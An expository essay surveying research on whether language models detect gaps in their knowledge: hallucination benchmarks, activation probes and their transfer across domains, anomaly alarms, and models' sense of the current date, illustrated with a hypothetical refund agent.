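The refund agent could make the same mistake with a coat from a famous brand whose warranty terms it never learned. Recognising the brand's name would switch off the warning, and the agent would supply terms that sounded right for the brand. It would reply more cautiously about an obscure brand whose terms it also hadn't learned.

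Ferrando and colleagues also searched for directions whose activity differed between right and wrong answers to questions a model had attempted, which is closer to what the agent would need here. The best one, in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma, had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on news reports of things nobody had yet disclosed or determined, such as the cause of a fire. So there is some internal trace of a missing fact as well as of an unfamiliar name, but the trace of a missing fact separates cases much less cleanly.

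### Familiar is not the same as reliable

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and correctness on the same names. The study tested four models from the Bielik family of Polish language models, ranging from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), Brzezinka collected 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones that looked plausibly Polish. The models had to say in one sentence who or what each was.

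Brzezinka took the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had produced its answer, and calculated how concentrated they were. One of the two measures squares each neuron's activation, divides by the total of the squares to get that neuron's share, and adds up the squared shares. It is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity, and 1/1000 if a thousand neurons contribute equally. Neither measure needs labelled examples, but Brzezinka used labels to pick the layer and measure that worked best. This selection inflates the results, so he repeated it on randomly shuffled labels, and in 95% of the shuffles the best AUROC was below about 0.71. With the real labels, the AUROC for distinguishing famous names from invented ones was between 0.95 and 1.00 in every domain and model. A probe reached 0.99 to 1.00, and mostly kept working when trained on one domain and applied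 to another.

The measures separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00, so they probably weren't just detecting odd strings of letters in the invented names. They were much worse at separating obscure athletes from invented ones, at 0.70 to 0.82. The signal therefore mostly tracks whether the model has encountered a name, and is a weak guide to whether the name belongs to a real person.

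For the athletes, Brzezinka also sampled five answers per name and had another language model grade them. An athlete counted as fully correct only if all five answers passed.

| Model size (parameters) | AUROC, famous against invented athletes | Famous athletes fully correct, strict grading | Fully correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
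| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The strict grading sometimes failed answers only because they had hit the length limit. Under either grading, correctness rises steeply with model size, while the familiarity signal is near its ceiling even in the smallest model, whose activations distinguish Robert Lewandowski from an invented footballer almost perfectly. Small models typically identified real people like him correctly and then added false honours, such as a world championship for Lewandowski.

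Telling right from wrong answers about famous athletes was much harder. In the 11-billion-parameter model a probe reached 0.93, but the wrong-answer group contained only nine athletes, and Brzezinka treats the result as suggestive. The concentration measures did no better than the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer. Disagreement among the five sampled answers had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87, but these cover all 126 athletes, and the models almost certainly got nearly all the obscure and invented ones wrong. A signal could therefore score well by detecting unfamiliar names, so these AUROCs can't be compared with the results for famous athletes alone.

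The Bielik models hardly ever acted on any of this. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, Brzezinka counted two refusals and one evasive reply. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it did not prevent them. Gemma-4-12B, given the same instruction, declined in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure ones. It also did so for 7 of the 42 famous ones, which may be less of a mistake than it looks, because a less Polish-centred model may not know people who are famous in Poland. The gap in Bielik is thus one of control, and probably results from how its developers trained it.

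Brzezinka suggests using the concentration measures to detect unfamiliar names and send questions about them to a search tool or a person. For the refund agent, this would flag questions about many hearing-aid manufacturers with almost no overhead, but it would miss questions about the famous coat brand.

### Terms that refer to nothing

Invented terms make a convenient test because any informative answer about them is wrong, so nobody has to compile an answer key. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated 62,411 invented terms by recombining parts of real ones. Examples include "entermolecule chemistry", the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human" and the "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any candidate that occurred in a corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers and code. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and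 when and where it originated. They measured the share of responses that did not abstain.

Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters failed to abstain on 16.2% of the questions about existence and 33.4% of those about meaning. Failure rates varied far more by model than by question. Llama 3.1 8B failed to abstain 7.3% of the time overall, and Gemma 3 12B did so 73.3% of the time. For some models, the rate also changed drastically with the wording of the question. On a subset of invented terms, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, set to reason briefly, wrongly accepted the existence of only 4% but supplied a place of origin for 73%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the existence of 3% and supplied a meaning for 35%.

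These models may be able to detect that a term is spurious but go along with a user who assumes it exists. That would be a problem for the refund agent, since customers don't usually ask whether the regulation they are quoting exists. Alternatively, asking whether a term exists may invite a "no", so that a habit of saying no raises the score, as it could in *AwarenessBench*. Not every model showed the pattern. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 14% of the invented terms as real but gave a date for only 1%.

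Across the benchmark, abstentions may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer. When Jung and Gonen tested common, real concepts, most models abstained much less than on invented ones, so their abstentions were at least partly selective. But the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. Some abstentions also contained errors. In a hand-checked sample of 64 replies counted as abstentions, 17% made false statements about related matters.

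Larger models were not reliably better at recognising invented terms. In the Qwen 3 family, the share of invented terms for which a model supplied a meaning fell from 23% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8% at 14 billion, then rose to 14% at 32 billion. In Llama 3, it rose from 26% at 8 billion to 51% at 70 billion. Training on a subject also had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, failed to abstain on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for its general counterpart. SaulLM 7B, a legal model, failed to abstain on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model. A shop that switched to a legal model for its consumer-law claims could therefore get an agent that knows more law but is also more likely to explain statutes that don't exist.

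Deployed agents rarely encounter invented terms, but they do encounter rare ones. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented concepts and on real concepts that occurred at most 15 times in the corpus. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare concepts, but only at 0.32 with abstention on common ones. Invented terms are therefore a fair stand-in for rare ones when predicting how often a model will abstain. This also fits the Bielik result that activations hardly separate obscure subjects from non-existent ones. Search tools help with invented terms because an empty result strongly suggests that the term isn't real, but a search for a rare term may return a few pages and the model may still answer incorrectly.

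Unfamiliar material in a prompt can also make a model less reliable on matters it otherwise gets right. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, placed 100 statements in the prompt before asking whether a true statement was correct. Some sets of statements were about well-known fictions, such as the cartoon city of Bikini Bottom, and others were about newly invented cities, drugs or words. Across 21 open models, the invented material generally made models abandon more of the true statements they had previously accepted than the well-known fictions did, often more than half. A claim full of unfamiliar product names might therefore lead the agent to make mistakes even on points it could otherwise have settled.

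### Whole subjects

A new product line introduces a new subject as well as new names. A model may have seen every word in a question about audiology or contract law and still not know the answer. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their developers, runs a benchmark that tests for such gaps. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A typical question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The models have no search tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

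A grading model sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). The benchmark then reports three figures:

- Accuracy is c / (c + p + i + a).
- The hallucination rate is i / (p + i + a), the wrong answers as a share of all responses that are not correct.
- The index is 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), which runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common.

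The hallucination rate excludes correct answers and describes what a model does when it fails to get a question right, so it is not the share of answers that are wrong. The rate in *PhantomBench* differs because it counted every response that did not abstain.

In November 2025 only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero on the index, so a model that declined every question, scoring zero, would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 at high effort was more accurate, at 39% against 36%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning it gave wrong answers to about 49 of every 100 questions. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead mainly to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy.

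According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the old ones. A year later, on 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, at 54. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.1's index of 46 means that it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. It held back on the other 10%, so it gave wrong answers to roughly 70% of the questions it did not get right.

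The table compares a model with those figures to a hypothetical one with Argon's hallucination rate and 50% accuracy, and it counts partial answers as abstentions. Argon's own accuracy must have been a little below 50%, because its index was no higher than 46.

| Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 70% | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| 50% | 4% | 50 | 2 | 48 | 48 |

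The indices are almost equal, but most users would prefer one model to the other. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right one does good, the bold model scores 68 − 22L and the cautious one 50 − 2L, so the cautious one is better whenever L exceeds 0.9. If L is 9 for refunds, the bold model scores −130 and the cautious one +32. The bold model is better for someone who checks every answer and so loses little from a wrong one.

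The spread suggests that knowledge and willingness to abstain vary largely independently. A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In September 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed for the earlier version of the benchmark was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that would be right half the time, but answered only a random tenth of the questions, would have a rate of about 5%. The rate can also rise when a model learns more. If the cautious model in the table learned 40 of the facts it had declined to give, it would have 90 right answers, 8 abstentions and the same 2 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would rise from 4% to 20%.

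For a shop choosing an agent, scores by subject matter more than overall scores. At the benchmark's launch, models from three different companies led in the six domains, so the best model overall was not the best in every domain. Artificial Analysis's current chart by subject scales each column from the worst model to the best. It helps a buyer pick a model for law or health, but it does not show whether any one model more readily declines to answer in its weak subjects. Showing that would require each model's accuracy and hallucination rate in each subject. A model with a constant hallucination rate of 70% gives 22 wrong answers in 100 in a subject where its accuracy is 68%, and 49 in a subject where its accuracy is 30%. To keep wrong answers at 22 in the weaker subject, it would have to cut its hallucination rate to 31%.

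None of these figures measures discrimination, because nobody knows how the models would have answered the questions they declined. If the cautious model would have got all 48 of them wrong, it recognised nearly every gap in its knowledge. But if it would have got 18 of them right, it knows as much as the bold model, with 68 potential right answers, and has withheld 18 of them to avoid 30 errors. In that case the two could be the same model with the same confidence signal, set to answer at different thresholds. A signal with an AUROC of about 0.88 would be enough to produce both rows of the table. To find out which is true, a tester would have to make the model answer the declined questions and count the right answers.

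## Whether internal warning signals survive a change of domain

Suppose the shop's engineers want an alarm that goes off when the refund agent is about to settle a claim wrongly. They record the agent's activations on 2,000 past clothing claims and train a probe to distinguish the claims it got right from those it got wrong. The probe works well on new clothing claims. There is a simple argument that it will fail once the hearing aids arrive:

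1. A detector of incompetence has to learn from examples.
2. Detectors that learn from examples are reliable only near the conditions those examples came from.
3. Contexts beyond a model's competence tend to lie far from those conditions.
4. Therefore the detector is weakest where the shop needs it most.

Most of the evidence comes from training a detector on one kind of task and applying it to another to see how reliable it remains.

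### From trivia to other tasks

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran an early test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained a model with 52 billion parameters to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. For each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, they sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target, so 20 correct answers meant a target of about 0.67. The model produced its estimate from the question alone, through an extra output they added to the network.

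On new trivia questions, the estimates were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. Without further training, the AUROC was 0.93 on simple arithmetic, 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on school maths word problems and 0.61 on completing stories. Training on all of these tasks except the word problems raised the AUROC on word problems to 0.75.

Calibration transferred worse than discrimination. The detector trained on trivia mostly gave estimates that were too low on new tasks, and its estimates on the stories were uniformly low. If the shop's probe failed in this way, the agent would hand over hearing-aid claims that it could have settled, which is the less expensive mistake when a wrong refund costs a lot. But the shop could not rely on the estimates being too low, because after the broader training they were too high on word problems.

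Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, repeated the test with a much simpler detector and six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations h at the last token of each trivia question, before the model had written anything. They averaged them separately over the questions the model went on to answer correctly (μ₁) and incorrectly (μ₀). The difference between the averages gives a direction, w = μ₁ − μ₀, and the score of a new question is how far its activations lie along that direction from the midpoint μ:

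score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

For comparison, they trained a classifier on the same trivia results using only the question text. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Direction in the activations | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (new questions) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
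| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| School maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

For five of the six models, the text classifier was a better detector on trivia than the one based on activations. It had presumably learned which trivia questions look hard, and those cues were of little use elsewhere. The activation-based detector transferred much better, which would make sense if a failed search for a fact leaves a similar trace whatever the subject. But neither method worked on math word problems after training on trivia, and more trivia examples did not help. A direction learned from the word problems themselves did reasonably well, so the activations contain some sign of mathematical failure, but in a different direction from the one learned from trivia.

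### Many directions instead of one

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) compared such directions across seven datasets, using probes that read the activations at the end of an answer. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two sets of general-knowledge questions gave directions with a similarity above 0.7, and probes transferred well between them. Probes for biology and mathematics transferred badly, and most pairs of directions had a similarity below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues call these pairs nearly orthogonal, which is too strong for pairs close to 0.5. A similarity of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a network of this size would have a similarity very close to zero.

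Training on a mixture of the other six tasks did not solve the problem, nor did any weighted combination of their directions. The model's activations clustered by task, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small compared with the distance between clusters. A probe trained on clothing claims could therefore draw the boundary between right and wrong answers in the wrong place for hearing-aid claims.

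A probe that works well on familiar material can still fail on new material. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that separated true from false statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer of a network onwards. On the same statements with "not" inserted, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning that they classified nearly every true statement as false and vice versa. Probes in the middle layers worked on both the original and the negated statements.

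### Five degrees of shift

Studies of transfer have used different probes, models and datasets, and they have reached conflicting conclusions. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, built a common test called ProbeDrift and trained more than 2,000 probes, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They kept each set of test questions fixed and moved the probe's training data away from it in five steps, always with 1,800 training examples. For a trivia test, the training data were:

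- other questions from the same trivia collection;
- a mixture of nine other datasets, some with questions and some with texts to summarise;
- a single other set of questions, about medicine;
- three sets of summaries;
- a single set of summaries, of dialogues.

They scored each probe by its prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, one discards answers one by one, starting with those the probe marks as most uncertain, and tracks the average correctness of the answers that remain. The ratio compares the area A under this curve with the areas for discarding at random and for an oracle that always discards the worst answer:

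PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

A perfect ranking has a prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of 1, a random ranking has a PRR of 0, and a ranking worse than random has a negative PRR. With two right and two wrong answers, a perfect ranking discards the wrong ones first, so the share of right answers goes from 1/2 to 2/3, 1 and 1, which averages 0.792. Random discarding averages 0.5. A probe that discards a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one gets 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 1, which averages 0.667. Its PRR is its gain over random discarding divided by the perfect ranking's gain, which is 0.167/0.292, or 0.57. The AUROC of the probe's ranking is 0.75.

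The results for Llama are each averaged over three test sets. The short answers averaged about two words and the long ones about 38.

| Probe's training data | Middle layer, short answers | Final layer, short answers | Middle layer, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Mixture of nine others | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
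| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Every shift reduced performance, but larger shifts did not always reduce it more. The middle-layer probe did worst on short answers after training on a single dataset for the same task, so variety in the training data may matter as much as similarity to the test data. The differences among the last three rows may also be partly noise, since repeating one of these conditions with new random seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.05.

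Some design choices that made little difference on familiar data mattered much more after a shift. Averaging the activations over all tokens of the answer gave a PRR of 0.58 on familiar data, against 0.57 for using only the last token. After training on a different task, the figures were 0.25 and 0.09. Engineers who tested only on familiar data would have had little reason to choose averaging.

Stacey and colleagues conclude that the activations still contain information about correctness after a shift, but encode it differently. They projected the activations onto two dimensions chosen to predict correctness on the training data. Better and worse answers separated partly when the training data came from the same dataset, and hardly at all when it came from a different task. Yet new probes trained on each dataset still worked on that dataset, so the information must have been present. The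 activations on hearing-aid claims may therefore contain a usable sign of error, but the shop would need hearing-aid claims with known outcomes to find it.

The near-chance results on long answers are less certain because they depend on how the answers were marked. Most were marked by a program that checks whether an answer is consistent with a reference. Its rankings agreed well with a human judge's on short answers (0.84, where 1 is perfect), but poorly on news summaries (0.32). When GPT-5 marked answers to a set of biomedical questions, for both training and testing, the probe's PRR was 0.69 after training on the same task, 0.31 after training on the mixture and 0.46 after training on a different task. These drops are still substantial, but the probe kept much of its performance.

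### Signals that need no examples of failure

Some detectors don't need to learn from labelled successes and failures. The simplest is sequence probability, the probability the model assigned to its own answer, calculated as the product of the token probabilities. In ProbeDrift, it had a PRR of 0.57 on Llama's short answers. The middle-layer probe scored higher than this in the probe's training domain but lower after every shift. Only one previously published method in the comparison beat sequence probability in any shifted setting, by 0.02, and that method was partly based on sequence probability.

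Sequence probability is an exception to the claim that detectors must learn from examples, but the exception is easy to overstate. ProbeDrift changes the probe's training data and keeps the test questions the same. Sequence probability uses no such training data, so it scores 0.57 at every step by construction. A bad choice of training examples therefore can't spoil it, but ProbeDrift doesn't test whether it would stay informative if the questions changed.

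Sequence probability was no better than chance on long answers, with a PRR of −0.01. One likely reason is that a long answer can be correctly worded in many ways. Kadavath and colleagues point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but a model divides its probability between them. Sequence probability also falls with length. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a 40-token answer about 0.015, whether or not they are right. But length can't be the whole explanation, because measures that average over the tokens also did poorly. Unreliable marking of long answers probably contributed.

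Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found a similar pattern in computer programs. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b each wrote up to ten programs per problem, then answered yes or no when asked whether each one was correct. The researchers trained detectors to predict whether a program would pass its tests, using the model's activations and probabilities at the point where it answered. They trained each detector on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and applied it to programs in another.

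When the language changed, the AUROC of a probe fell from 0.88 to 0.79 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.86 to 0.69 for gpt-oss. The AUROC of the model's probability of answering "yes", which needs no training beyond one setting, stayed within 0.01 of its original value for both models, at about 0.76 and 0.69 respectively. The probe therefore remained slightly better for Qwen3-Coder but not for gpt-oss. However, the "yes" probability's AUROC was stable mostly because the same programs appear in both averages. When the problems changed from contest puzzles to practical tasks that call software libraries, its AUROC for Qwen3-Coder fell from 0.82 to 0.65.

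Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model's yes-or-no answer was right, which is closer to the refund agent's task of reviewing its own decision. Probes trained on contest puzzles had AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.83 for the two models on those puzzles, but 0.48 for both on the practical tasks, slightly worse than chance. Both benchmarks consist of Python problems, so even a seemingly modest change of domain can make a probe useless.

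Warning signals may survive a change of domain better if they come from the features in a model's activations that cause its answer. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) argues for using these rather than features that merely correlate with the answer's correctness. To find causal features, researchers copy part of the activations from one input into another and check whether the answer changes to match. Huang and colleagues found that such features predicted correctness better than others after a shift, on tasks from recalling facts to following instructions. Campos and colleagues adapted the method to code with mixed success. When the programming language changed, it predicted whether Qwen3-Coder's verdict was right with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary probe. Both had scored 0.76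 before the change. The method had no significant advantage for gpt-oss, and it did not transfer reliably between benchmarks.

These detectors respond in large part to the difficulty of the problem. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that read only the problem, before any code was written, predicted success as well as one that also read the program (0.89 for both). After a change of language, every method had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64 when distinguishing correct from incorrect programs for the same problem. A detector like this could help the shop decide which claims to send to the clerk, but it could not reliably choose the best of several draft decisions on one claim.

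### What counts as far

The argument conflates distance from the detector's examples with distance from the model's training data. A hearing-aid claim is far from the clothing claims a probe was trained on, but the model behind the agent may have been trained on a lot of text about hearing aids. In that case the probe is unreliable even though the agent is competent. This is roughly what happened when P(IK) was too low on tasks the model could often do.

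ProbeDrift varies only the distance from the detector's training examples. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead varied the distance from the model's training data. They made true and false statements look less like ordinary text by adding typos, inserting negations, rearranging the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested new probes on the altered statements, so the probes themselves faced no shift.

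For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on simple statements was at least 0.96 before the changes, and it fell as the text became less predictable to the model. The same happened across four model families and with a method that asked the model whether a statement was true, even on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their usual form. Unlike in ProbeDrift, new examples did not restore the signal, which suggests that the information itself had weakened. Labelled hearing-aid claims would therefore help the shop less if they were also written in a way that was unfamiliar to the model.

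Contexts beyond a model's competence tend to be far from its training data. Haller and colleagues cite earlier work in which models performed worse on less predictable prompts. But the shop's other two changes, the amended consumer code and the replaced database, barely move the agent's inputs away from that data. The activations would resemble those on claims that the agent used to settle correctly, so the probe would raise no alarm. The argument predicts that detectors will fail far from the training data, so it does not cover these failures.

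### Alarms for the change itself

The engineers could instead build an alarm that detects unfamiliar claims and leaves open whether the agent can handle them. Conformal anomaly detection does this with a guarantee about false alarms. It needs some score of how strange an input is, and a calibration set of ordinary inputs that played no part in designing the score. With n calibration claims, a new claim gets the value

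p = (number of calibration claims at least as strange + 1) / (n + 1).

Suppose there are 99 calibration claims, all about clothing, and three are at least as strange as the new claim. Then p is 4/100, or 0.04, which sets off an alarm with a threshold of 0.05. If the new claim comes from the same source as the calibration claims, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

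This guarantee holds for any score, however bad, so it doesn't ensure that the score will catch a shift. If the engineers assigned each claim a random number as its strangeness, they would still have false alarms on at most 5% of clothing claims, but they would also catch at most 5% of hearing-aid claims. To catch more, they need a score that is higher on hearing-aid claims, and only experiments can show whether a given score is.

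Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested one such score in *Polysemantic Dropout*, using two specialised medical models, one for eye care and one for mental health. They switched off the most active neurons in a layer, a few at a time, until the model's answer changed in meaning. They hypothesised that answers within a model's speciality would survive the loss of more neurons, so they counted an answer that changed early as strange. They combined the results from three layers while preserving the guarantee. The AUROC for separating questions in the speciality from other medical questions was 0.83 and 0.91 for the eye-care model, and 0.95 and 0.96 for the mental-health model.

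These figures measure how well the method detects a question's subject, so a correct answer about Covid-19 still counts as something to flag. The score may also depend on a question's format. Multiple-choice questions made up 41% of those whose answers changed most easily but only 10% of those whose answers were hardest to change, and one of the two outside datasets contained only multiple-choice questions. If no layer's answer changed within the limit of 30 neurons, the method assumed that the question was in the speciality and so could not flag it. This happened with only 3% of questions for the eye-care model. At high thresholds, the mental-health model also had more false alarms than the guarantee allows, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to calibration data that did not fully represent the speciality.

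The shop may learn more from the rate of alarms than from any single alarm. If about 5% of claims normally set off the alarm and 30% do this week, the context has probably changed, even though nobody can tell which of those claims the agent will get wrong.

Small changes of subject are harder to detect than large ones. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) trained a detector only on text within an agent's intended scope, using records of which features tend to follow one another from layer to layer. The detector had more trouble separating different requests within one dataset than one dataset from another. With the smaller of two Gemma models, it did especially badly on a dataset of 150 specific kinds of request, many of which activated the same features.

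Stacey and colleagues combined a check for distance from the training data with an error detector. Their method relies partly on a probe when an answer is close to the probe's training data, and switches to sequence probability when it is distant. On Llama's short answers, it had a PRR of 0.66 with no change of domain, 0.61 after training on the mixture and 0.57 after larger shifts, and it never did worse than sequence probability alone. On long answers, the method was close to chance after every shift because sequence probability was no better than chance. The shop has a better fallback, since it can send distant claims to the clerk.

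## A world that has changed since training

None of these alarms would go off when Parliament amends the consumer code, because customers would describe their coats as before. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) report a real case of this in *LLMLagBench*. They asked Llama 3.1 70B a question that depended on whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed attention. The European Union had set its limit at that level in February 2024. The model based its advice on older American standards, which allow more lead, and gave no hint that its information might be out of date.

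The refund agent could avoid the same mistake by inferring from the date of a claim that the law may have changed, then looking up the current code or asking the clerk. If someone shows it the new text, it should take that text seriously. The agent can go wrong by misjudging the present date or where its knowledge ends, or by treating genuine evidence of later events as false. The same inference applies to software that has changed since training.

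### What year the model takes it to be

Unless the prompt contains a date, a language model can estimate the current date only from its training data. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that models have two separate notions of the current year.

The associative year shows in a model's grammar. After the words "In 1960 there", a model is likely to continue with "was". After a late enough year, it is more likely to continue with "is" or "will". The associative year is the first year for which the past-tense verbs are less probable than the others:

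p(was) + p(were) < p(is) + p(are) + p(will)

The declarative year is the year a model gives when someone asks for it, averaged over ten phrasings.

A model's associative year, the year at which its verbs change tense, comes from pretraining. Across 13 pretrained models, it differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. The declarative year, which the model gives when asked, settles only during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the billion-parameter model OLMo2-1B gave years that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between phrasings. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it always answered 2023. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 200 added to every four-digit number in the data, the resulting model gave the year as 2223, but its verbs still changed tense at 2022.

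Without a date in the prompt, both notions fall near the end of the training data. That is a poor guess at the current date, because people use a model only after its training has ended, often for a year or more. A model whose data end in 2024 would do better to guess 2025 or 2026.

Developers can correct the guess by stating the date in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this by telling versions of OLMo2-1B that the current year was 1900, then 1901, and so on up to 2250. A version whose fine-tuning had included a line stating the date gave the right declarative year in 94.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% for a version without it. But the better version's associative year matched the stated year in only six of the 351 cases (1.7%) and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

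The 1.7% overstates the problem for deployed models, since a refund agent would not be told that the year is 1900. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, a realistic distance from the training data, the associative year moved to 2029. The match may be partly luck, because the model's verb tenses over the whole range of years fitted 2029 poorly, and a prompt for 2041 moved the associative year only to 2024. Results varied among larger and newer models. The stated year always matched the prompt for both Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, but the associative year matched in 53.3% of cases for the 27B model and only 1.1% for the 9B model.

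A date in the prompt therefore reliably changes the date many models give, and probably any calculation they do with it, such as counting the days since a purchase. It may leave older associations in place. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the associative year's influence only on verbs, not on other output such as which version of a law a model cites. A model that writes out its reasoning could also compare the two dates explicitly, whatever its grammar implies.

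*ViAdminShift* (2026) comes closer to the agent's problem. It tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local units. When a question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, most of the models that knew about the reform still answered as if it had not happened. For units that the reform had absorbed into others, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer 89–100% of the time. The other four, which include Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, did so 6–70% of the time, and adding a post-reform date to the system prompt reduced this to 0–38%. The refund agent might likewise quote the old refund period even if its training data included the amendment, perhaps because far more text describes the old rule.

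### Where its knowledge ends

An agent that has the right date also needs to know which facts its training covered. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. The facts are share prices, Federal Reserve decisions, and monthly figures such as inflation rates. One question asks for the inflation rate in June 2023 and offers 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. In a second version, each value appears twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once with an admission of guessing, so a single choice gives both an answer and a claim about whether the model knows it.

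A model can get many such questions right without remembering anything, because economic figures often barely change from month to month. Qian and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on 1,340 facts, excluding figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Because the Federal Reserve leaves interest rates unchanged in 78% of months, they also gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight. With these controls, chance accuracy is about 0.27.

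GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38%. These two figures are not quite comparable, because the claims cover all 2,226 facts. The paper's breakdown by period implies that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the controlled ones. Its accuracy also includes lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest at chance, then

accuracy = k + 0.27 × (1 − k),

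which makes k about 0.67 for GPT-5. The table applies both corrections to the four largest models. The estimates of k are rough, since a model may know enough to rule out some options but not all.

| Model | Correct | Estimated share known | Share claimed | Correct when claiming to know | Correct when denying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 45% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 36% | 65% | 48% |
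| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 29% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 22% | 52% | 58% | 29% |

On these estimates, only GPT-5 clearly understates its knowledge, although Qian and colleagues conclude that most frontier models do. Llama claims to know more than twice as much as it does. DeepSeek-V3.2 claims to know about the right amount, but its claims are a poor guide to which facts it knows. Within a given period, it was only 8 percentage points more accurate on the facts it claimed to know than on the others, compared with 39 points for GPT-4o.

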